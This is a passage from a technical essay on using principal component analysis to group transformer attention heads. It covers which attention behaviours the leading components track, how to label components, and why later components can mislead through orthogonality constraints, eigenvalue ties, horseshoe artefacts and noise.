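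To measure variation between texts, Li and colleagues calculate the within-head part directly. Their score, which they used to choose heads for replacement, is the average squared difference, over all cells, between a head's pattern on one text and its average pattern. The score also depends on how concentrated the attention is, so a low score does not always mean that a head ignores content. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, doubling half the weights and setting the others to zero gives a squared change of 0.001 in that row. If a head moves all its attention from one token to the next, the squared change is 2. Consistent with this, the selected heads spread their attention more widely than unselected heads at similar depth, and gave 19% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the unselected heads.

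AP-MAE's clusters show the same variation more roughly, and the amount of variation differs between models. Most heads in the 3B model have only a few clusters. Many heads in the 7B model have a wide variety, especially in later layers, and the 15B model has fewer such heads than the 7B. A single average would poorly represent heads with such varied clusters.

A head's average can be stable even when its attention varies in this way. If half of a large collection resembles text 1 and half resembles text 2, head C will average about 0.5 on any random half of the collection, so it will score very well on a split-half test. With few texts, the averages instead include some of the within-head variation. For M independently chosen texts per head, about 1/M of S_within ends up in the covariance of the averages, or about a tenth with ten texts. Keeping each head as a cloud, as in the Motifs pipeline,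 preserves the difference between heads B and C, provided that the distance between clouds takes their spread into account.

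## Which behaviours do the leading components track?

The embedding determines which differences between heads PCA can detect, and the set of heads analysed determines which of those differences explain the most variance. In a language model, the leading components should usually track a few broad contrasts: attention to the first token versus nearby text, attention to the current token versus the previous one, and narrow versus wide attention. This expectation is based on how PCA ranks components by variance and on counts of how heads behave. There is little direct evidence for it, because few published analyses identify the behaviour that a particular component tracks.

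### Why broad differences come first

Suppose a fraction p of the heads differs from all the others by an amount d on some feature, and the heads are otherwise identical. If one divides by the number of heads, the variance of that feature is

p(1 − p)d².

If half the heads give the first token 0.8 of their attention and the other half give it 0.1, the variance across heads is 0.25 × 0.49, or 0.12. If only 3% of heads show a behaviour with the same gap, its variance is 0.014, about a ninth as much. Matching 0.12 would take a gap of about 2, but shares of attention can't differ by more than 1.

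The factor p(1 − p) also shrinks as p approaches 1, so a behaviour that almost every head shares contributes little variance. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) describes fixed patterns that replace a head's attention with the same weights for every text. About 90% of these patterns have a diagonal, so tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. In about 40% of heads, most of the weight goes to the special tokens that mark the start of a text or separate its parts. If both behaviours were all-or-nothing and had the same gap, attention to special tokens would produce 2.7 times as much variance as the diagonal, although fewer than half as many heads show it. Real diagonals vary in strength, which narrows the difference.

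Few features could vary as much between heads as attention to the first token. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured this attention on Wikipedia sentences in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. They found that 57% of all attention goes to the first token. Heads in the initial layers give it little, while some later heads give it over 97% of their attention.

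Vig and Belinkov left first-token attention out of their other measurements because they considered it uninformative. Among the remaining weights, the average distance a head attends back still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens across heads in sentences that averaged 27.7 tokens. Heads also differ in the kinds of words they attend to, but each preference is strong in only a few heads. For example, one head in layer 9 gives nouns 43% of its attention, compared with 21% for the average head. A gap of 22 percentage points in a single head adds almost nothing to the variance across 144 heads.

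A component can contrast narrow with wide attention only if the data include heads of both kinds. The eight invented heads from the first section divide all their attention between the current, previous and first tokens, so none of them is wide. Suppose we add four heads that spread their attention over a long text and give each of those three tokens only 0.02. The first two components still contrast mainly the first token with the other two, and the current token with the previous one, but they now explain 48% and 30% of the variance. A third component, with loadings of about (0.66, 0.66, 0.35), explains the other 22% and separates heads that concentrate on those three tokens from heads that attend elsewhere.

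### How a component gets its label

A researcher usually starts with the loadings. In the eight-head example, the first component has loadings of (0.41, 0.41, −0.82), so it contrasts attention to the current and previous tokens with attention to the first token. Loadings describe behaviour less directly when the columns are not features of a pattern. In *Structural Inference* (2025), each column is an attention head and each row is a dataset at one stage of training. The entries measure how heads respond to different kinds of data, so a loading shows how much a head contributes to a component. The researchers standardised the columns to prevent heads with large values from dominating.

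The next step is to inspect the patterns of the highest- and lowest-scoring heads on several texts, because looking at only one end can mislead. In the example, a researcher who saw only the lowest-scoring heads would call the first component "first-token attention". That name fits the low end, but the highest-scoring heads have no single behaviour in common, since half attend to the current token and half to the previous one. Heads near zero are also worth inspecting, because they may not resemble a mild version of either end.

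Researchers can also correlate the component's scores with direct scores for known behaviours. If the direct score is itself one of the features, the correlation follows from the PCA:

correlation = loading × √λ / s,

where λ is the component's eigenvalue and s is the standard deviation of the feature. For the eight heads, this gives:

| Share of attention | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
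| Current token | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Previous token | 0.58 | −0.82 |
| First token | −1.00 | 0 |

The first component correlates equally (0.58) with current-token and previous-token attention, so it cannot be labelled a current-token component. Because these correlations only restate the loadings, a direct score that was not part of the embedding is better evidence for a label.

*WavePrune* (2026) calls a head slash-dominant at a distance of Δ tokens if, in at least a fraction 1 − η of the rows, the token Δ places back receives a weight of at least 1 − ε. With ε fixed, the fraction of rows that pass can serve as a score, using Δ = 0 for current-token heads and Δ = 1 for previous-token heads. Suppose one head gives the previous token a weight of 0.9 in 80% of rows and 0 in the others, while a second gives it 0.72 in every row. The mean weight on the previous token is 0.72 for both heads, but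 with ε = 0.2 the first scores 80% and the second scores 0.

A component can correlate strongly with a behaviour and still be mislabelled as tracking it. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention connects words that stand in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Head 11 in layer 4 has the highest score in GPT-2 small, 0.42. That head attends to the previous token almost regardless of content, and its attention varied between sentences by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores well because neighbouring words in those sentences have a 42% chance of being grammatically related. A component that tracked previous-token attention could therefore also correlate with grammar.

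A fourth method is to rebuild a head's embedding from one component, by adding the head's score times the loadings to the average head. If x̄ is the average, s₁ the score and a₁ the list of loadings, the result is x̄ + s₁a₁. For a current-token head in the example, this is

(0.275, 0.275, 0.450) + 0.43 × (0.41, 0.41, −0.82) = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10).

The real head has shares (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The first component alone reproduces its low first-token attention but splits the rest evenly between the other two tokens, which none of the eight heads does. Adding the second component recovers the true shares.

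If the embedding is a flattened pattern or a distance profile, a reconstruction from component scores can be plotted and compared with real attention. Handcrafted features such as entropy can also be reconstructed, but they don't determine a pattern. The scores must stay within the range found in real heads. For example, a score of −1 on the first component would give attention shares of (−0.13, −0.13, 1.27), which no head can produce because shares must lie between 0 and 1.

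### Each component is a contrast

Suppose a ninth head divides its attention evenly between the current and previous tokens, with shares (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The table shows its position on the components of the original eight heads, along with the position of a head that attends to both the previous and first tokens.

| Head | Current | Previous | First | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
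| Current-token | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Previous-token | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.49 |
| Current and previous | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0 |
| First-token | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Previous and first | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.25 |

The ninth head and a first-token head both score zero on the second component because each gives the current token as much attention as the previous token. Only the first component separates them, but it gives the ninth head the same score, 0.43, as a current-token head or a previous-token head. Refitting the PCA with the ninth head included leaves both directions unchanged and shifts the explained variance slightly, to 62.5% for the first component and 37.5% for the second.

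A head's score on the first component can rise because the head attends more to the current token, more to the previous token, or less to the first token. A high score therefore does not measure the strength of any single behaviour. A label such as "first token versus nearby tokens" describes this range better than "local attention", which would suggest that all heads at the positive end do the same thing.

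### What published analyses report

The overview of *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* lists PCA as a step in its pipeline but gives no loadings, explained variance or labels for the components. Without these, we can only use general reasoning to infer which behaviours the leading components track. The project's map of heads doesn't depend on labels because it uses distances between heads in the PCA space. If all the components are kept, these distances are the same as in the normalised table of features.

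*Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough* (2020), an earlier study of an audio model, also used PCA in a supporting role. It flattened each 500-by-500 attention pattern into 250,000 numbers, reduced these to 900 with PCA, and then to two with t-SNE, a nonlinear method that tries to keep close neighbours together. Of the 12 heads on the plot, two had diagonal patterns, three usually had sparse ones, and the rest had vertical stripes, which appear when many tokens attend to the same place. These groups match the expected contrasts, but the axes come from t-SNE, so they have no loadings and do not correspond to principal components.

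Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, report explained variance for attention heads in two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats the patches as tokens. An additional token, called CLS, gathers information about the whole image. For each of 50,000 images, the researchers recorded the maximum, mean and standard deviation of each head's attention from the CLS token to the 256 patches, which gave every head 150,000 features.

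| Heads in the PCA | Number | Variance explained by the first two components |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 72 | 18.8% |
| Larger model | 144 | 14.1% |
| Both models | 216 | 14.0% |

If the variance were spread evenly over all possible components, two of them would explain about 3% in the small model and 1.4% in the larger one. The first two components therefore stand out, but the plot leaves out more than 80% of the variance, so two heads that look close together on it may be far apart in the full table.

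The scores change steadily with depth. In the small model, the average position of a layer's heads generally lies between those of the layers before and after it, but some heads in the final layers lie closer to early heads than to heads in neighbouring layers. The larger model shows a similar progression, with more scatter in the middle layers.

Książek and colleagues colour the heads by layer and do not assign a behaviour to either component. Calling a component "depth" would describe the plot without explaining what the heads do differently. If the CLS token put all its attention on one patch, the features would be a maximum of 1, a standard deviation of 0.06 and a mean of 0.004. Unless the researchers rescaled the columns, nearly all the variance comes from the maximum. In that case, the components probably track how sharply the CLS token focuses on a single patch, and on which images,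 which is a form of the distinction between narrow and wide attention.

The plot is less informative about which heads the model needs. When the researchers trained reduced versions of both models that kept only 24 heads, the retained heads were scattered widely across the two components.

### Groupings found without PCA

If the broad contrasts are real properties of heads, other methods should find similar groups. The first layer of GPT-2 small allows a detailed comparison, because one can separate the effects of position and content on its attention. The six heads described earlier, whose attention decays over about 50 tokens, are half of that layer. The full set of 12, numbered from 0, looks like this:

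| Heads | Effect of position | Behaviour with content included |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Mostly the last five tokens | Detect familiar short sequences of tokens |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Slow decay over about 50 tokens | Gather information about the recent context |
| 1 | Slow decay | Attends to nearby copies of the current token |
| 5 | Nearly uniform | Attends to copies of the current token anywhere |
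| 11 | Nearly uniform | Unclear |

A PCA of positional features would probably recover the second column, since heads that attend five tokens back differ clearly from heads that attend 50 or more tokens back. It would place head 1 with the six context heads and head 5 with head 11. To recover the third column, the embedding would have to record whether a token has appeared before. Within the group of six, heads 6 and 9 have almost the same positional pattern, but head 6 gives more weight to keywords and head 9 weights tokens fairly evenly.

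Older studies of BERT found related groups. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. For each pair of heads, they added up the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, over all tokens. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the heads on a flat map. The heads formed several clear clusters, which often matched behaviours the researchers had already measured, such as attention to the separator token, [SEP], or to a neighbouring token. As in DINOv2, heads in the same layer were often close together.

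Their counts also show that the important contrasts depend on the model. Most BERT heads give little attention to the current token, so current-token attention is unlikely to be a leading component there. BERT has no causal mask, so its heads can attend to later tokens, and five of them give more than half their attention to the next token. Four heads give more than half to the previous token. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to [SEP]. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so broadly that they typically give no single word more than 10% of it.

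Jensen–Shannon divergence, like the distance between flattened patterns, ignores how far apart the attended tokens are. A previous-token head is therefore as far from an ideal next-token head as from a separator head.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, started from the look of the patterns. They labelled about 400 by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false and missed labels) of 0.86. They used five classes:

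- *Vertical* patterns show attention to special tokens.
- *Diagonal* patterns show attention to the previous or next token.
- *Vertical and diagonal* patterns combine the two.
- *Block* patterns show attention within one of two separate sentences.
- *Heterogeneous* patterns have no distinct structure and vary with the input.

The third class resembles the last head in the table of mixed heads, which attends to both the previous and the first token and scores zero on the first component. Kovaleva and colleagues gave this mixture its own class, while PCA puts it between the two behaviours it combines. The heterogeneous class is harder to place because its patterns have little in common, so no single component is likely to represent them. It holds an estimated 32% to 61% of patterns, depending on the task, and the researchers suspected that it contains most of the linguistically interesting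 attention.

Guan and colleagues instead grouped BERT's heads by distance and also found diagonal, vertical and wide attention. This agreement supports the broad contrasts, but the three studies aren't fully independent, because all of them examined BERT and two used features or classes suggested by earlier inspection.

Kovaleva and colleagues' classification also concerns attention weights only. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeats it after subtracting the part of each pattern that cancels out when the head combines its value vectors. This made vertical patterns less common and block and diagonal patterns more common. A component that tracks attention to special tokens may therefore partly reflect weight that has no effect on the head's output.

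### Why the same patterns recur

These patterns appear in many models partly because of how the models encode position. Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. When the model compares a query with a key, the rotations partly cancel, so position affects the result only through the distance between the two tokens.

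Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, examined heads whose attention concentrates at a fixed distance in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B they found such heads at distances of 0, 1 and 2, and others at more than 500 tokens. Before rotation, the queries of such a head point in nearly the same direction for every token, and so do its keys. The words then make little difference, and the raw score depends almost entirely on the distance k:

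z(k) = Σ A_l cos(θ_l k + φ_l).

Here θ_l is the rotation speed of pair l, and A_l and φ_l determine the height and starting point of its wave. Suppose three waves of height 2 have speeds of 2, 1 and 0.5 radians per token and are shifted so that they all peak at k = 1. The previous token gets a raw score of 6. The current token and the token two back get about 2 each, because the waves no longer peak together there. After the softmax, the previous token has about 54 times the weight of either neighbour. A wave with a speed of 0.001 would add nearly the same amount to all three scores and hardly change the result. Cheng and colleagues also found that fast and medium rotations create the pattern and slow ones contribute little.

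The pattern persisted with random prompts, so it does not depend on meaningful text. The researchers also proved that training produces such heads in a shallow model, provided that the token vectors point in similar directions and the rotation speeds meet a certain condition. These conditions are sufficient, but the pattern could also arise in other ways.

*Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains attention patterns, including attention to the first token, mainly by query self-similarity, which is how little a head's query changes from one token to the next. If the queries change little and a slow rotation dominates, a key that scores highly now also scores highly at the next step. Attention then stays on the same token, often the first, and forms a vertical line. If both queries and keys change little, moving one step forward in both leaves the raw score nearly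 unchanged, so similar scores continue along diagonals. When the queries change a lot, attention jumps irregularly, as it does in heads that retrieve relevant words from across a long text.

Yang and colleagues also explain why some heads have several parallel diagonals. If one rotation of speed θ dominates, the score repeats every 2π/θ tokens. They tested this on a Qwen2.5 head that has a single diagonal and a dominant rotation that repeats only every 2.4 million tokens. When they moved the large key values to faster rotations, regularly spaced diagonals appeared.

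Yang and colleagues argue that diagonals don't have to come only from fast rotations, while Cheng and colleagues find that fast and medium rotations dominate. These claims are partly compatible. Similar queries and keys explain why the score stays constant along each diagonal, whatever the rotation speed, but not why one diagonal scores much higher than the next. A rotation that takes 2.4 million tokens to repeat barely changes between neighbouring tokens, so a sharp previous-token pattern must get its precision from something else, such as fast rotations.

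GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each position instead of using RoPE and still has previous-token heads, so RoPE can't fully explain them. In its early previous-token heads, raw scores rise toward later positions, but the current token scores lower because the head suppresses tokens that match the current one. The causal mask removes all later tokens, so the previous token has the highest score. PCA would place such a head close to a RoPE head with the same pattern, despite the different mechanism.

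Attention patterns driven by position look much the same on every text, so averaging across texts preserves them better than it preserves patterns driven by content.

### Why induction heads can stay hidden

Induction heads may not stand out in the leading components because, on ordinary text, they usually find no match and attend to the first token instead. Suppose an induction head finds a match for 10% of tokens, gives the matching position 0.9 of its attention in those cases, and puts all remaining attention on the first token. On average, 0.91 of its attention then goes to the first token and 0.09 to matches, so its average attention would classify it as a first-token head.

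Clark and colleagues saw a similar fallback in BERT. In one layer 8 head, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head picks out the correct verb 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP], so averaging over all words would make this look like a separator head.

Adding an induction feature to the table helps only if the texts contain enough repeats. Suppose 30 of 1,024 heads are induction heads like the one above, and all the others score zero on the feature. The feature's variance is then 0.00023, about 530 times smaller than the 0.12 for the first-token contrast at the start of this section. If the text is instead a random sequence followed by a copy of itself, half the tokens have a match, and the average induction share rises to 0.45. This makes the variance 25 times larger, but still about a twentieth of the variance of the first-token contrast.

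Even after standardising, several correlated columns for first-token attention or distance could outweigh the single induction column. Induction heads are even harder to find with only positional features. Three known induction heads in GPT-2 small have almost uniform positional preferences, so they look like heads that gather information from the whole text.

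## Why do later components mislead?

Later components are harder to interpret than the first, though a researcher might turn to them to find rare behaviours such as induction, which contribute too little variance to appear in the leading components. The first component only has to be the direction of greatest variance. Every later component must also be orthogonal to the earlier ones, and it usually has less variance. Its loadings therefore depend more on the orthogonality constraint, the mix of heads in the collection, and chance.

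### Forced right angles

PCA places every component at right angles to all earlier ones, but the ways heads differ need not be at right angles. Suppose heads vary independently in how much attention they move from the first token to the current token and how much they move from the first token to the previous one. With the features in the order current, previous, first, these directions are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). They are 60° apart, so no two principal components can match both.

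Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, a review for climate scientists, work through a case with this structure. Two quantities vary independently with variance 1, and a third equals minus their sum. If the first two are current-token and previous-token attention, measured from their averages, and the third is first-token attention, the covariance matrix is

| | Current | Previous | First |
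|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Previous | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| First | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The first component is proportional to (1, 1, −2) and explains 75% of the variance. The second is proportional to (1, −1, 0) and explains 25%. The second component looks like a trade-off between current-token and previous-token attention, although the two kinds of attention are independent in these data.

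The original eight-head example had the same two components, but its heads came in three separate types. The loadings alone therefore can't show whether heads form types or vary continuously. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate this problem with three datasets that have the same principal components: an oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

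The distortion often mainly affects the later component. Suppose current-token and previous-token attention are still independent, with standard deviations across heads of 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The components now explain 86% and 14% of the variance.

| Direction | Current | Previous | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real: from first token to current | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| First component | 0.65 | 0.10 | −0.75 |
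| Real: from first token to previous | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Second component | −0.49 | 0.81 | −0.32 |

The first component is within 7° of the larger real difference, but the second is 37° away from the smaller one. Heads gain previous-token attention entirely at the expense of attention to the first token, but a researcher reading the second component's loadings would conclude that the gain comes mostly at the expense of current-token attention.

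Distance profiles can produce a similar mixture. Suppose several heads attend around 20 tokens back, so each profile f(k) has a bump there, and the bump varies in height and position. Changing the height adds a multiple of f itself. Shifting the bump by a small distance δ gives

f(k − δ) ≈ f(k) − δf′(k) + ½δ²f″(k),

where f′ has two lobes and f″ has three. Monahan and Fyfe's analysis of a jet stream that varies in strength and latitude has the same mathematics. The single bump and the three-lobed shape are not at right angles, so they can't both be components. When shifts in position dominate, the first component has two lobes and the second is a blend of the other two shapes. The proportions of the blend depend on how large the two kinds of variation are. A three-lobed loading pattern therefore doesn't require a group of heads that attend at three distances.

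### Near-equal eigenvalues

If two components have the same eigenvalue, software still returns two specific axes, but their directions are arbitrary. If Sa = λa and Sb = λb, then S(ca + db) = λ(ca + db) for any numbers c and d, so every direction in the plane of a and b satisfies the eigenvalue equation.

The eight-head example would have such a tie if the three kinds of heads were equally common. With nine heads, three of each kind, the covariance matrix has 0.1225 on the diagonal and −0.06125 everywhere else, so the eigenvalues are 0.184, 0.184 and 0. Removing any one head breaks the tie, and which head is removed determines the first component. The last row of the table is the case from the first section with four current-token heads.

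| Current-token, previous-token and first-token heads | First component | Second component | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | arbitrary | arbitrary | 50%, 50% |
| 2, 3, 3 | previous vs first | current vs the rest | 57%, 43% |
| 3, 2, 3 | current vs first | previous vs the rest | 57%, 43% |
| 3, 3, 2 | current vs previous | first vs the rest | 57%, 43% |
| 4, 2, 2 | current vs the rest | previous vs first | 60%, 40% |

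All rows have the same three attention patterns and differ only in how many heads have each one. Increasing the number of current-token heads from two to four swaps the first and second components. So if two models have the same kinds of heads in different proportions, their second components may describe different contrasts.

Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly equal, but even a small difference may be due to chance. In 1982, the climate scientist Gerald North and colleagues derived a rule for the typical error of an eigenvalue, which Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, restate as

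Δλ ≈ λ√(2/N),

where N is the number of independent observations. With 144 heads, the error is about 12% of the eigenvalue. A component that explains 10% of the variance then has an error of 1.2 percentage points, and one that explains 9% has an error of 1.1. The gap between them is only one point, so the data can't show which is really larger.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so an analysis of all of them has no sampling error in the literal sense. The rule instead estimates how much the components might change with a comparable set of heads, such as those of a retrained copy. It also assumes that the heads are independent, but Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer of BERT often behave alike. Successive months of weather aren't independent either, so Quadrelli and colleagues treat 168 months as about 150 independent ones near the ground and 110 in the stratosphere. A similar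 correction for heads would increase the estimated error.

Quadrelli and colleagues also estimate how far a component turns toward a neighbour. If γ is the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger, the typical angle in radians is

√γ / ((1 − γ)√N).

| Smaller eigenvalue / larger | 144 heads | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7° | 2.5° |
| 0.8 | 21° | 8° |
| 0.9 | 45° | 17° |

The formula assumes small angles, so the 45° figure means only that the two components mix thoroughly. Reducing the error for a ratio of 0.9 to below 6° would require about 8,200 independent heads, about eight times as many as Llama-3-8B has.

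Later components are less certain even when the ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues stays the same, because they can mix with larger components as well as smaller ones. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the combined error with 144 heads is about 8° for the first component and 11° for the third. In practice, later eigenvalues also tend to be closer together. In the small DINOv2 model that Książek and colleagues analysed, the 81.2% of the variance outside the first two components is spread over at most 69 others, an average of 1.2% each, so many neighbouring eigenvalues must be nearly equal.

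Such components can still carry information. In *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Gille advises treating two components with nearly equal variance as a coupled pair. The plane they span may be well determined even when the axes within it are not. In the nine-head example, every valid pair of axes gives the same plane, with the three kinds of heads at the corners of a triangle. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between heads, so a map built from these distances, as in *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, doesn't depend on which axes the software returns, provided the analysis keeps both components.

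### Waves and arches

A single gradual difference between heads can produce several components. Suppose five heads attend back over a long text, their attention decays exponentially with distance, and they differ only in the decay length τ. The share of attention that goes at least 10 tokens back is s = exp(−10/τ). The shares for 0–9, 10–19, and 20 or more tokens back are therefore 1 − s, s(1 − s) and s². A PCA of these three features gives the following scores.

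| Decay length in tokens | 0–9 back | 10–19 back | 20+ back | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| 8.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 28 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.49 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| 95 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | −0.62 | −0.08 |

The first component has loadings of (0.70, 0.02, −0.72), so it contrasts near with far attention, and it explains 96% of the variance. The second has loadings of (−0.43, 0.82, −0.39) and explains the other 4%. The decay length alone determines each head's scores on both components, so the heads that score highest on the second have no separate behaviour at middle distances (10 to 19 tokens back). Labelling this component "middle-distance attention" would wrongly suggest that they do.

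Plotting one score against the other gives an arch. PCA guarantees that the scores are uncorrelated, and here the second score's rise over one half of the range offsets its fall over the other. Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. Monahan and colleagues give the simpler example of a normally distributed quantity with mean zero, which is uncorrelated with its own square even though it determines the square.

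A small share of variance isn't a reliable sign of an arch either. If we standardise the three columns, the second component explains 33% of the variance instead of 4%. The shares for 10–19 tokens back differ little between heads, and standardising gives them the same weight as the other two columns.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain why such arches are common. They consider n objects in a hidden order, with object i at position x = i/n between 0 and 1. The dissimilarity between two objects is 1 − exp(−d), where d is the distance between their positions. This function rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it tells nearby objects apart better than distant ones. Classical multidimensional scaling, which is closely related to PCA, then gives approximately

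first axis: sin(3.67(x − ½))

second axis: cos(6.39(x − ½)), minus a constant.

Each eigenvalue is about 1/(1 + a²), where a multiplies (x − ½). Solutions with larger a have more waves and less variance. The first three axes account for about 52%, 18% and 8% of the total variance, although the objects differ in only one respect. The sine peaks slightly before the ends of the range, so the ends of the arch curl inward and form a horseshoe. Contrary to some descriptions, the second axis is therefore not a quadratic function of the first.

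The horseshoe doesn't require the exact exponential form. Diaconis and colleagues, citing a follow-up by Jan de Leeuw, note that their matrix has a property called total positivity. With this property, the scores on the first axis can be arranged to rise steadily along the hidden order, while those on the second rise and then fall, so plotting the two always gives a horseshoe.

Several groups of objects can produce several horseshoes. Diaconis and colleagues applied their method to the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. The first axis (eigenvalue 0.132) separated the two parties, and the other two (0.0076 and 0.0063) mainly ordered members within one party each. Similarly, if the first component separated first-token attention heads from local heads, and each group varied gradually in strength or reach, the next two components might each describe the variation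 within one group. A researcher could mistake these components for two new behaviours.

In a distance profile, the loadings can also form waves. A head that attends strongly 30 tokens back usually also attends fairly strongly 31 tokens back, so neighbouring columns rise and fall together. Suppose the covariance of columns j and k is c(j − k), which depends only on how far apart they are, and the columns form a ring. For a wave of frequency ω that fits the ring,

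Σ c(j − k) cos(ωk) = C(ω) cos(ωj),

where the sum runs over k, and C(ω) is the sum of c(m) cos(ωm) over all separations m. The wave keeps its shape when multiplied by the covariance matrix, so it is an eigenvector. If c(m) falls off smoothly, C(ω) is largest for slow waves, and they become the leading components. On a long line instead of a ring, the result holds approximately.

Monahan and colleagues describe such waves in data where each point is partly a copy of its neighbour plus noise. The waves appear whether neighbours are strongly or weakly related, and the size of the domain determines their length. In distance profiles, the slowest wave would therefore span about 256 tokens in a 256-token text and about 1,024 tokens in a 1,024-token text. Real profiles usually vary more at short distances, which would distort the waves. Even so, a component that changes sign at 130 tokens does not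 necessarily reflect anything heads do at that distance.

These artefacts have misled researchers in other fields. Some geneticists interpreted gradients and waves in PCA maps of human genetic variation as traces of ancient migrations. John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed in 2008 that similar waves arise whenever genetic similarity falls off with geographic distance. Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that PCA also produces waves from smooth or slightly shifted signals, which are common in neuroscience. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) summarises the typical signs: each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance.

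The same problem affects studies that follow heads over training or through the layers. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA turns a long random walk in many dimensions into smooth curves. In the limit of many steps and dimensions, the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k², so the first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. A plot of the leading components looks orderly even though the walk has no preferred direction. They also found that the distribution of variances over the training of a large image classifier resembled that of a random walk with drift. A smooth path of head scores across checkpoints, or the steady progression with depth in DINOv2, is therefore weak evidence of an organised process.

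Some waves are real, however, such as the regularly spaced diagonals that Yang and colleagues traced to rotary position encoding. Unlike the length of a phantom wave, their spacing does not grow as the text gets longer. Kitouni and colleagues discuss the circle that appears in a PCA of a model trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The model averages the positions of two numbers on the circle, and the slice the average falls in gives the answer.

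They also trained models to predict properties of atomic nuclei, and found that the components of the number embeddings formed a helix. Two results suggest that this was more than an artefact. There was a split between even and odd numbers, which smoothness would not produce, and the models kept most of their accuracy when the researchers set all but the first few components to zero. The second result is evidence that the retained components matter to the predictions as a group, but it does not support interpreting each one separately, because rotating the axes within the group would leave the predictions unchanged.

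### Noise that looks like structure

PCA finds components even when there is nothing to find. Suppose p features are independent random noise with variance σ², measured on N heads. The true eigenvalues are all σ², so no direction is special. But in any finite collection, some features happen to rise together, and PCA picks the directions in which these coincidences add up. For large p and N, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory gives the limits of the observed eigenvalues:

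λ_max ≈ σ²(1 + √(p/N))² and λ_min ≈ σ²(1 − √(p/N))².

The table gives these limits for features with unit variance.

| Noise features | Heads | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 144 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 144 | 2.53 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 1.49 | 0.61 |

In noise with 50 features and 144 heads, the first component has about 15 times the variance of the last. It explains 5% of the total variance, compared with 2% if the variance were spread evenly. The eigenvalues fall steadily, much as they might for real data with many weak behaviours. The first component also has some loadings larger than others, which makes it easy to invent a label for it.

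Standardising can amplify noise in an attention analysis. If nearly all heads give the same small share of attention to full stops, the differences between them may come mostly from the choice of prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these differences a variance of 1, the same as first-token attention. Using more prompts reduces the noise in the original feature, but standardising enlarges the noise that remains, unless there are enough prompts for real differences between heads to outweigh it.

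The limits above apply to independent features. Noise that affects several features together can produce larger eigenvalues. For instance, if an unusual prompt makes a head attend farther back than normal, its average attention distance, entropy and share of recent attention change together.

Noise can also hide real structure. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, describe an abrupt threshold in genetic data of a given size. Differences between populations just below the threshold are essentially undetectable, while those a little above it are easy to detect. For one real direction with variance ℓ among noise features of variance 1, the threshold is

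ℓ = 1 + √(p/N),

or 1.59 with 50 features and 144 heads. A real difference with a variance of 1.5 would be 50% stronger than the noise, yet the first component would point in a largely unrelated direction. With a variance of 2, the observed eigenvalue would be about 2.7, just above the noise limit of 2.5. Even then, the component would be about 46° from the true direction. An eigenvalue above the limit can therefore show that there is some structure while the loadings remain a poor description of it.

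Quadrelli and colleagues calculate that in real data too, the largest observed eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small. A steep fall from the first components to the last therefore partly reflects the limited number of heads.

### Rows that sum to one and the causal mask

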